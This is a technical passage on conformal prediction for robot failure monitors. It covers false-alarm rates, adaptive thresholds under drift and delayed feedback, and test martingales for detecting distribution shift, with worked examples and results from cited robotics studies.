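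share of successes left unflagged = b + (w − b)/(2p − 1).

The formula is useless when about half of the episodes succeed, as with OpenVLA, because the two accuracies are then nearly equal. It works for π₀ on LIBERO, where 84.2% of episodes succeeded. All results are averages over α = 15%, 20% and 25%, so the false-alarm rate should be about 20%. The table gives the calculated rates for seven of the twelve scores compared.

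| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* | 6% | 7% |
| *SAFE*, summed outputs | 6% | 10% |
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 11% | 51% |
| Density of familiar data, from Xu and colleagues | 14% | 32% |
| Distance from familiar data | 14% | 55% |
| Novelty score from a trained and a fixed network | 18% | 30% |
| STAC | 19% | 36% |

On familiar tasks, eleven of the twelve scores had calculated false-alarm rates between 4% and 21%, and the twelfth, based on clustering, had a rate of 40%. On new tasks, ten of the twelve had rates between 27% and 55%. All twelve used the same kind of conformal threshold, so the increase is strong evidence that the change of tasks caused most of the excess.

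The figures are rough because the success rate on each random selection of tasks may differ from the overall 84.2%. If only 75% of episodes on the new tasks had succeeded, the false-alarm rates on those tasks would change by up to 7 percentage points, but the same ten scores would still have rates above 20%.

The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* flagged far fewer successes than its nominal level allows, on both kinds of task. Fewer false alarms are good for an operator, but the result is slightly puzzling because a conformal band should flag about 20% of exchangeable successes. The paper pads finished calibration episodes with their last score, which may have raised the limit. Chance may also have contributed, since the calibration set for familiar tasks had only 35 episodes, about 30% of which shaped the band.

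Its real-robot tests covered two groups of tasks, moving cubes and handling kitchen objects, with 12 calibration episodes for each group. Each group had 36 test episodes on familiar tasks and 40 on a new task, with success rates of just over 60%. Balanced accuracy was high enough for the simple bound on the false-alarm rate to be informative. The detector flagged at most 7% of successes on the familiar cube tasks, 17% on the new cube task, and 6% on both the familiar and new kitchen tasks. All four bounds are below the target average of 20%, although each test had only about 20 to 25 successes.

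### Checking the program and checking the assumption

An engineer with one pool of successful episodes can check the program by dividing the pool at random into calibration and test sets many times and averaging the false-alarm rates. This check can't reveal a failure of exchangeability, because random division makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. Without ties, the average false-alarm rate over all possible divisions is exactly (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), whatever the episodes look like.

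Ward and colleagues, for example, used 32 random splits for their cable-handling monitor. If each limit was the highest of seven maxima, then by the ranking argument 87.5% of normal episodes should go unflagged, and they measured 88%. The agreement suggests that the calibration code probably works, but it doesn't show whether the rate will hold for next month's episodes.

To test the assumption, the engineer has to calibrate the monitor, freeze it, and record new successful episodes in the conditions where the robot will work. To show with 95% confidence, for example, that this particular monitor has a false-alarm rate below 5%, the engineer needs 59 such episodes with no alarms, or 93 with at most one alarm in total. A monitor whose true rate is only slightly below 5% will usually fail this test, so it makes sense to calibrate at a level lower than 5%.

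Suppose the engineer tests for a violation by collecting 200 new successes and concluding that the false-alarm rate is above 5% if 16 or more trigger an alarm. This test would wrongly reject a monitor with a true rate of exactly 5% in 4% of cases, and would catch one with a rate of 10% in 86% of cases. The 200 successes should come from many days and starting conditions, because episodes recorded in one afternoon may share the same lighting and camera position and so provide less information than the same number of independent episodes.

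## Adaptive thresholds and long-run average error

The limits described so far stay fixed once set, and many produced more false alarms than their targets allowed when the tasks or surroundings changed. Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can make such a limit wrong, and that long deployments need adaptive calibration or refitting.

An adaptive threshold moves in response to its own errors. It controls only the average error over a long sequence, which it can keep close to a target without exchangeability. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains that a guarantee for each point in time needs assumptions about the data, while long-run average coverage is a weaker goal that concerns only the fraction of errors over many steps.

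### Moving the error level after each outcome

The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for forecasts that arrive one at a time. At each step the algorithm gives an interval, then sees the true value and records an error if the value lies outside. It then adjusts the working error level α_t:

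α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target, err_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small positive step size. The next threshold is the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the calibration scores.

For a failure monitor, an error is a false alarm. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each false alarm lowers the working level by 0.0095, which raises the threshold. Each step without a false alarm raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 such steps reverse the change from one false alarm.

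Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The average can therefore be far from the target only if the working level has moved a long way from its starting value. But the level can't go far. Below 0 the threshold is infinite, so errors are impossible and the level rises again. Above 1 the threshold is minus infinity, so every step is an error and the level falls. Since one update changes the level by less than γ, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

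|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This derivation involves no probability. The bound holds for any sequence of scores, including one that an adversary picked to defeat the monitor.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with γ = 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed limit failed badly for Fannie Mae shares, while the adaptive limit kept coverage near the target. They chose the four stocks in their main plots because the fixed limit clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined.

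### Why this is not an episode guarantee

Suppose a monitor meets its target of raising alarms on 5% of steps, measured over successful episodes of 200 steps. It then averages ten alarm steps per episode. If one alarm stops the robot, the monitor could interrupt most successful episodes while still meeting its target.

The bound says little about a single episode either. With γ = 0.01, a starting level of 0.05 and 200 steps, it allows a deviation of

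(0.95 + 0.01) / (0.01 × 200) = 0.48,

or 48 percentage points from a target of 5%. This figure makes the method look worse than it is, because it mainly limits how far the error can fall *below* the target. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, treat the two directions separately. The average can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.03 here. At most 8% of the steps, or 16 out of 200, can therefore be false alarms.

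That limits the number of alarm steps but doesn't prevent the first one. It also means that a few episodes can't contain nearly all the alarms, which would be the most favourable way of reaching 5%. If every episode starts at a level of 0.05, none can have more than 16 alarm steps, so an average of ten requires at least 10/16, or 62.5%, of the successful episodes to contain an alarm.

The threshold can keep fluctuating even when conditions are stable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, studied a close relative of this method on independent data from one fixed distribution. They proved that with a constant step size, the coverage at individual steps is 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often. When coverage is 0, the threshold is so low that every score would trigger an alarm.

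### When the answer comes late

A forecast can be checked soon after it is made, but a failure monitor's alarm usually can't be checked until the episode ends, because an alarm at step 10 is false only if the robot goes on to succeed.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed the case where each outcome arrives τ steps late. If τ is 5, the level at step 6 depends on the level and error at step 1, the level at step 7 depends on those at step 2, and so on. The delayed method is therefore τ interleaved sequences, each following the ordinary rule. If they all start at the same level, the bound on the average error is τ times as large as without a delay.

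For successful episodes of 200 steps with feedback at the end, τ is 200. Without a delay, the bound falls to one percentage point after 9,600 steps, or 48 episodes (again with γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05). With the delay, it takes 9,600 episodes, because each of the 200 sequences gets only one update per episode. The bound still controls only the share of steps, not the share of episodes.

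How much a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt consider the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when each error resembled the one before it, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when the data switched between regimes. A robot whose camera slowly gets dirty could tolerate a delay of one episode, but one working beside a window on a cloudy day might not.

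*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows outcomes to arrive at different times, up to a maximum delay. The link between total error and the final working level still holds exactly, but the level can drift further before the corrections arrive.

### When the answer never comes

If the alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. An engineer might count every stop as a false alarm and update the threshold after each episode. The threshold then rises until the monitor stops only about 5% of all episodes. If the robot would fail in 20% of all episodes, the monitor can catch at most about a quarter of the failures. Counting every stop as correct is worse, because the monitor never records an error and the threshold falls until every episode triggers an alarm.

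*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that never learns whether its predictions were right. In each round it either makes a prediction or asks for the correct label, but not both. The algorithm asks for labels in randomly chosen rounds, on average a fraction T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. The expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most a constant times that fraction, even if an adversary chose the data in advance.

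In a random tenth of episodes, a robot operator could have the monitor record its alarms without stopping the robot, while a person stands by to prevent damage. Only these episodes would update the threshold. Because they are chosen at random, the bound on excess false alarms also applies in expectation to the other episodes, but reaching a bound of the same size takes ten times as many successful episodes. This is feasible for a robot that folds towels but much harder to justify for one that operates on patients.

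Feedback can also be missing because nobody has time to collect it. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that can track only a limited number of pending predictions and chooses which to follow and for how long. The operator of a large robot fleet has much the same problem with unreviewed recordings.

### Updating once per episode

If the operator cares about interrupted episodes, the simplest repair is to make the episode the unit of the update. Let e_j be 1 if the j-th successful episode raised any alarm and 0 otherwise. After each success, the engineer sets

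α_{j+1} = α_j + γ(α − e_j)

and takes the next limit from the 1 − α_{j+1} quantile of the calibration episodes' maximum scores. Failed episodes leave the level unchanged. The derivation is the same as before, with N successes in place of T steps, so the share of successful episodes with a false alarm converges to α.

With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, the number of false alarms exceeds 5% of the successes by at most six. There can be no more than 11 false alarms in the first 100 successes and 56 in the first 1,000, whatever happens to the robot or its surroundings.

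These false alarms can still come in one long run. If 300 successes pass without a false alarm, the level rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the monitor could then raise false alarms in 22 successes in a row before the level drops below zero. The total over all 322 episodes would be within the bound, but an operator who started at the 301st would see a false alarm in every one of their first 22 episodes.

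A small calibration set causes a different problem. Huang and colleagues calibrated their surgical monitor on 19 successes at α = 5%, the lowest level that 19 episodes allow. If its limit adapted in this way, a false alarm in the first episode would push the level below 5% and make the limit infinite. For every γ, each later success would recover one nineteenth of the drop, so the monitor would stay silent during the next 19 successes and any failures among them. The false-alarm rate would be right because the monitor could not raise an alarm during this period.

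More calibration episodes make infinite limits less likely. With 199 episodes, the lowest usable level is 0.5%, and at γ = 0.01 the level falls below that only after five false alarms in a row. Dixit and colleagues avoid infinite limits in their application by capping them at the largest physically possible error.

### Moving the threshold itself

Another way to avoid infinite limits is to adjust the threshold directly. In quantile tracking, the threshold q follows the rule

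q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where the step size η has the same units as the score. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, showed that adaptive conformal inference is a special case of this rule, applied to the ranks of the scores. They proved that tracking the scores themselves also gives long-run coverage as long as the scores are bounded, even if nobody knows the bound.

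In the nine-episode example, the limit starts at 8.0 and α is 0.2. With η = 1 and one update per success, a false alarm raises the limit by 0.8 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.2. If scores never exceed 10, the limit can't rise above 10.8, so the number of false alarms never exceeds 20% of the number of successes by more than 2.8. The limit can temporarily exceed every possible score, but a few quiet successes bring it back into range.

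Quantile tracking is the first part of conformal PID control, which is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in engineering. The integral part adjusts the threshold more strongly as surplus errors accumulate, which gives long-run coverage even with unbounded scores. In place of the derivative part, a second model forecasts the next score, so the threshold can move before the errors happen.

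Forecasting the scores made a clear difference for weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official ensemble forecast's intervals missed the true value eight times, while those from conformal PID control missed it three times, against a target of two. Conformal PID control forecast the scores with a second model, which used data from all 50 states and could learn from errors elsewhere. A robot's scores might also be predictable, for example if they rise every afternoon as the light fades.

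All these controllers have settings that trade quick correction against narrow intervals. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore runs several controllers with different settings and combines them as conditions change.

### Step sizes that shrink

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates reduce the threshold's fluctuations by shrinking the update steps over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). On independent data from a fixed distribution, the threshold then converges to the correct quantile if that quantile is unique, and with continuous scores the error probability at each step converges to α. With one update per episode, the false-alarm probability for each new successful episode therefore approaches α, which is close to the guarantee of a fixed conformal limit.

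Shrinking the step size makes the worst-case guarantee much weaker. For scores between 0 and B, the average error after T episodes is within (B + η₁)/(η_T·T) of the target, where η_t is the step size at episode t. With B = 10 and a constant step size of 1, this bound is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 episodes. With steps that start at 1 and shrink as t^(−0.6), the bound is 69 points.

Small steps also make the threshold slow to follow a real change. The engineer can reset the step size to a larger value, but only after noticing the change. The average error still converges to the target if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly.

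### Controlling average loss

Not every decision has a natural prediction interval or alarm. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, replace the error with any loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and the threshold with a setting λ that makes the robot bolder as it increases:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

Here ε is the tolerated average loss. The guarantee requires a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The robot may thus need some time to become safe, as a moving vehicle does when it brakes. The average loss after t steps is then at most

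ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The condition is easy to satisfy for prediction sets, because an infinite set always contains the true value, but for a physical robot someone has to know that a safe setting exists.

One of their simulations suits this kind of guarantee. A robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the controller sets the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the controller kept the average failure rate at or below 5% and did as well as one that knew the true failure rates in advance. A missed item does little harm, and the harm is the same whenever it happens, so a factory would want to control the average.

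In a second simulation, a robot crossed a busy area from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains recorded paths of real pedestrians. The controller adjusted how strongly the planner avoided people, with a target distance of 2 metres. At the three highest learning rates, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that avoided regions from adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at each of its three settings, partly because the regions grew so large that the robot stood still and pedestrians walked into it.

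At its lowest learning rate, however, the conformal controller also collided with someone, even though it stayed 3.3 metres from the nearest person on average. A run can meet a target for an average by a wide margin and still include a collision. All these results come from a single recorded scene, so they illustrate the difference between the methods but are weak evidence of its size.

### Robots that can check their own forecasts

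Adaptive methods suit a robot best when it can soon observe the quantity it predicts. Dixit and colleagues used them to help a simulated drone dodge a flying frisbee. At each moment, the algorithm compares the frisbee's position with the predictions made one to ten steps earlier, then adjusts the safety margin for each prediction horizon. The coverage theorem applies only to predictions one step ahead, though.

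Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a drone avoiding a frisbee at each error level. At 5%, the adaptive planner found a feasible path throughout in 81% of simulations, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. At 2.5%, it found a path throughout in 84%, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. An earlier method with more cautious margins found a path in 90% of simulations at the 5% level and 87% at the 2.5% level, and the drone never hit the frisbee in those. At the 5% level, the drone passed an average of 2.7 units from the frisbee with the adaptive method and 5.0 units with the earlier one. The adaptive method's safety theorem assumes that the planner always finds a path, but at the 5% level it failed to do so in 19% of simulations. The researchers attribute these failures to margins that change abruptly when the learning rate is too high.

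In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used quantile tracking to decide when a robot should be careful. Their simulated car forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, and the tracked quantile measures how wrong these forecasts have recently been. If the forecast plus this quantile passes a limit, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. They also trained a policy that receives the forecast and quantile as inputs and learns how to use them.

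The table shows how long the car drove on average over 500 runs before it crashed or reached the 40-second limit. All policies were trained at 20 to 30 metres per second.

| Speeds allowed in the test (m/s) | Fast policy | Policy with the quantile as input | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
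| 20–50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Much of the switching policy's advantage comes from driving more slowly. At the same collision frequency, though, it drove faster than each of the policies that used other uncertainty measures, including an ensemble of five networks. The policy that learned from the quantile did worse, probably because it was trained only on small quantiles and hadn't learned how to respond to large ones.

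They then tested the switching rule on a real Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, which slowed down when its camera was likely to lose track of its position. Over three runs on each of three paths, the robot generally ended closer to its starting point than with the forecast alone, but usually took a little longer. Coverage on the hardest path averaged above the 80% target.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues prove a bound on the error rate over every stretch of W consecutive steps, so low error early on can't offset high error later. If the step size is a tenth of the highest possible score, roughly as in their tests, the error rate over the stretch exceeds the target by at most 11/W. This margin falls to five percentage points at 220 steps, or 22 seconds on the four-legged robot, which updated its speed ten times a second. The bound limits how often forecasts are wrong, not how often the robot crashes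 or falls.

They point out that their method assumes the robot can check its forecasts after a short time. A car can measure the distance to the next vehicle whether or not it has slowed down. A manipulation monitor that predicts whether the whole task will fail has no such measurement.

### Which guarantee to ask for

Updating the threshold at every step makes sense when each error does only a little harm and the true outcome is known quickly, as with grasps on a conveyor belt or short forecasts that feed a planner. If a single false alarm stops a long task, a fixed limit for the whole episode is better as long as conditions stay the same.

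Updating the threshold once per episode suits a robot that repeats a task hundreds of times while its surroundings slowly change, provided someone records how the episodes end. With only 30 episodes, the guarantee on average error is too loose to be of much use. Shrinking the update steps over time is worth considering when conditions are stable but the engineer started with few calibration episodes, because the threshold keeps improving as new successes come in.

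An adaptive limit can also hide a robot's decline. Suppose a gripper wears out and its successful episodes score higher every week. The limit rises with them and the false-alarm rate stays near 5%, but failures that would have triggered an alarm in the first week no longer do. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover missed failures. Engineers who use an adaptive limit should therefore record its value over time and use a separate test to detect lasting changes.

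## Test martingales: accumulating evidence without a fixed horizon

A worn gripper may slightly raise the score of every successful episode without pushing any over the limit, and a monitor that records only alarms misses this evidence. A test martingale combines such evidence into a single number, which starts at 1 and tends to grow only when behaviour is no longer normal. The engineer can check it after every episode for as long as the robot runs, and the chance of a false alarm over that whole time stays below a level chosen at the start.

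### Conformal p-values

The martingale works on conformal p-values, which show how high a new score ranks among n earlier ones:

p = (number of earlier scores above it + u × (1 + number equal to it)) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means an unusually high score. In the nine-episode example, a new episode with a maximum of 8.5 has only episode H above it, so p is (1 + u)/10, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2.

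Setting u to 1 gives a cautious version of the p-value, which is at most α exactly when the score exceeds the conformal limit for that α. The p-value therefore shows whether the alarm would sound and, if not, how close the episode came to triggering it. If the new episode is exchangeable with the earlier ones, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

### Betting against normal behaviour

A test martingale is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before seeing each p-value p, the gambler chooses a betting function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The capital is then multiplied by f(p). If each p-value is uniform and independent of earlier ones, the expected multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

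Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can get. Under normal behaviour,

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. The expected capital is still at most 1, and the gambler holds at least 1/α with probability P. So P/α is at most 1, which means P is at most α, however many bets the gambler makes.

With the bet f(p) = 0.5/√p and α = 5%, the limit is 1/α = 20. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 2.24, so four in a row raise it from 1 to 25, which crosses the limit. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71.

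*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice, but this bet is so aggressive that the bound is twice the true rate. Under normal behaviour, the capital averages 40 when it first passes 20. Since the game is fair, the chance of ever passing 20 is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A limit of 10 would give exactly 5%, and three p-values of 0.05 would be enough to reach it. For bets without such an exact solution, *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that an engineer can simulate the capital from uniform random numbers, since its distribution under exchangeability doesn't depend on the scores.

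The gambler may adapt each bet to earlier p-values but not to the raw scores behind them. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, explains that the game is fair only if the gambler sees nothing but the p-values. An engineer who changes the bet after studying the scores or watching the videos loses the guarantee.

### Choosing the bets

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced this way of testing exchangeability in 2003. They used power bets, f(p) = εp^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. The bet above uses ε = 0.5.

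A fixed bet typically loses capital during quiet periods. The expected capital stays at 1 only because rare large wins balance many small losses, and with ε = 0.5 the capital typically shrinks by 18% per p-value. Ten p-values of 0.5 leave 1/32 of the capital, and reaching 20 then takes nine consecutive p-values of 0.05 instead of four. Restarting statistics, a tool of change detection, avoid this. Vovk and his co-authors also proposed a mixture, which spreads the capital over all values of ε, so that some of it is in bets small enough to lose almost nothing.

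In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) used an estimate of the density of the p-values seen so far as the next betting function, instead of a fixed formula. They proved that if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to it, the capital eventually grows at least as fast as with any fixed betting function. They compared this plug-in martingale with the mixture on handwritten digits from US postcodes and on satellite images, both in their original order.

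| Data | Final capital, mixture | Final capital, plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 9,298 digits | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| First 1,000 satellite images | 0.013 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| All 6,435 satellite images | 560 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The satellite p-values had a second peak away from zero, where power bets lose capital. When Fedorova and colleagues shuffled the data, which makes it exchangeable, both martingales ended at about 0.01. With ε fixed at 0.5, the capital after 9,298 shuffled digits would typically be around 10⁻⁷⁸⁰.

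A plug-in martingale bets on any departure from uniformity, including an excess of p-values close to 1, so it could raise an alarm because the robot had become smoother than before. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) also learns its bets from past p-values but keeps the betting function monotone. This suits a failure monitor better because the relevant changes push scores up and p-values down.

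### All past episodes or one fixed set

Ville's inequality needs p-values that are independent of one another, and their independence depends on which scores each new score is ranked against. In the online version, each episode joins the comparison set after it is ranked, so the tenth is ranked against the first nine and the eleventh against the first ten. The resulting p-values are independent because, as *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) explains, the rank at which each new item enters a random ordering does not depend on how the earlier items were ordered among themselves.

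Robot monitors usually compare every new score with one fixed calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the resulting p-values are positively dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be small. With nine calibration episodes, the chance that the next four successful episodes all score higher than all nine is 1 in 715, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the p-values were independent.

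*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows that monitoring more scores does not remove the imbalance in a finite calibration set. A sufficiently flexible plug-in martingale would eventually fit this imbalance and exceed any limit, even though nothing about the robot had changed.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a martingale that ranks scores against 500 fixed reference scores, and acknowledges that it doesn't prove the condition Ville's inequality requires. The measured false-alarm rate was at most 1% for all four classifiers, but this result covers only the lengths of time tested.

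For a fixed calibration set, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) enlarges the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the set, they are valid for that particular set. Given the set, p-values from independent episodes are also independent. If the bets favour small p-values, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α + δ.

An engineer may want to keep the fixed set because it detects lasting changes faster. Suppose that after a change, every success scores above all nine old episodes, and the new successes are exchangeable among themselves. If each new episode is compared with the fixed nine, every p-value is below 0.1, and with the bet 0.5/√p the capital typically passes 20 after four episodes and keeps growing. If each is compared with all past episodes, the capital takes about six episodes to pass 20, then peaks near 67 after 19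 episodes and declines because the new behaviour has become the norm.

### Why steps are harder than episodes

The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, so a martingale that takes a p-value at every step, in order to stop an episode in progress, may lose its false-alarm guarantee.

Scores follow a pattern within each episode. In the nine-episode example, the nine scores at the third step, a difficult grasp, are the highest of all 36, so a normal grasp always gets a p-value of about 0.25 or less when ranked against the pooled steps. If grasping took ten steps with a p-value of 0.125 at each, the capital would grow by a factor of 32 in a good episode.

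Comparing each step only with the same step of earlier episodes removes the pattern, but neighbouring scores are still similar. If the score changes only every four steps, the martingale counts each win four times. With the bet 0.5/√p and a limit of 20, this increases the chance of ever raising a false alarm from 2.5% to 24%. The chance is 37% if the score changes every ten steps.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how overlapping data affects false alarms in time-series forecasting. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so the errors of two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. In a controlled test where the model was correct and nothing changed, a martingale with a nominal 5% level raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored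 the guarantee in that test. On real data, the same spacing cut the share of crossings from about 65% to 4%, although the guarantee is not proven there.

FIPER's windowed sums overlap in the same way. Spacing the windows out would remove the overlap, but the scores would still be correlated, and few episodes are long enough to contain many separate windows.

### Several samples from one camera image

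Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to avoid the problem by drawing several p-values from a single moment. Their main test was a simulated car braking from 90 to 100 km/h for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and another controls the brakes. The distance network was trained only on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In one episode with heavier rain, its error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

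Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution and reconstructs images from random samples of it. For each camera image, the detector

1. draws N samples and reconstructs an image from each,
2. measures how far each reconstruction is from the original,
3. ranks these N errors against those of 2,040 calibration images, which gives N p-values,
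4. combines the p-values in a mixture martingale that starts afresh with every image.

At each image, it then adds the logarithm of the martingale to a running sum, subtracts a constant δ, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold τ.

Their other detector measures how far a network's summary of the image is from the centre of the training data. This gives only one p-value per image, so the martingale has to combine the p-values from the last N images. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive images are correlated and that a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing even in normal conditions, but they argue that images within a short window are roughly exchangeable.

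They ran 200 episodes, of which 108 stayed in light rain and 92 went beyond it. Both detectors caught all 92. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, or the faster one where two tied.

| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay (images) | Median computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 18.7 | 37 ms |
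| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 18.5 | 75 ms |
| Distance from centre | 5 | 1 | 20.9 | 2 ms |
| Distance from centre | 10 | 0 | 17.8 | 2 ms |
| Distance from centre | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 2 ms |

A delay of 18 images lasts 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels more than 20 metres. With N = 20, the autoencoder needs 75 ms per image, but a new image arrives every 50 ms, so on the computer used in the tests it couldn't keep up with the braking system.

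These are good results for whole episodes, since each simulation stopped at its first alarm. But they come from tuning rather than from Ville's inequality. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 images, apparently on the same 200 episodes.

The p-values also don't meet the inequality's conditions. The N samples are independent only given the image, so a harmless image that is hard to reconstruct makes all N p-values small together. With the bet 0.5/√p, ten p-values of 0.05 would multiply the capital by 3,125. The paper's plots include an example, a normal drive in which the autoencoder's signal rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign. The p-value formula also omits the 1 that counts the new input, so an error larger than every calibration error gives a p-value of zero and an infinite martingale.

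In a second test, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them, because the detector flags unfamiliar images whether or not they lead to a crash.

Some failures can't show up in single images. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) simulated a camera that gets stuck and repeats one ordinary image, and found that the autoencoder detector did poorly. Its own method plays a short clip at double speed, in reverse or in shuffled order, and scores how badly a network guesses which change was made. Several such changes give several p-values, which Fisher's method combines into one. Four independent p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of 0.2%, much stronger evidence than a capital of 25. But the combined p-value is valid only if the engineer fixes the number of p-values beforehand. The false-alarm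 bound also covers only one clip, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a long drive, as it does with a pointwise threshold.

### One p-value per episode

If whole episodes are exchangeable, the engineer can restore Ville's guarantee by taking one number from each successful episode, such as its maximum score, and ranking it among all earlier ones. A martingale built from these ranks has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. By comparison, a limit that flags 5% of successful episodes would raise about 500 false alarms in 10,000 successes. However, the martingale can only detect drift across episodes, so it can't stop a robot that is about to drop something.

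Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) built such a monitor in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* and state that it isn't meant for interventions within an episode. They use one random image per episode because images from the same episode are so correlated that several unusual ones may provide no more evidence than one. A network compares this image with one from an old episode and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. A correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, which limits the false-alarm probability to 1%.

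The monitor was trained in a flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing in the morning and afternoon, then tested as evening fell. It was compared with the conformal martingale from *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) and with a version of that martingale that uses features from a trained network.

| Monitor | Average episodes until alarm | Changes missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without change |
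|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing which image is newer | 14.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal martingale | 161.2 | 34 | 2 |
| Conformal martingale, learned features | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |

Even a perfect guesser needs 13 episodes to reach 100 with these bets, so 14.5 episodes is close to the fastest possible. Luo and colleagues used a real robot that floats on a smooth table and docks with a target. After each episode, they covered a little more of the target with white strips. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before that first failure.

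The proof shows only that each guess has an even chance of being right, but a martingale needs this to hold given all earlier guesses. If the monitor repeatedly draws the old images from one small set, and that set happens to look unusual, the network will have an advantage on many guesses, just as a fixed calibration set makes p-values dependent. Using each old image only once avoids this.

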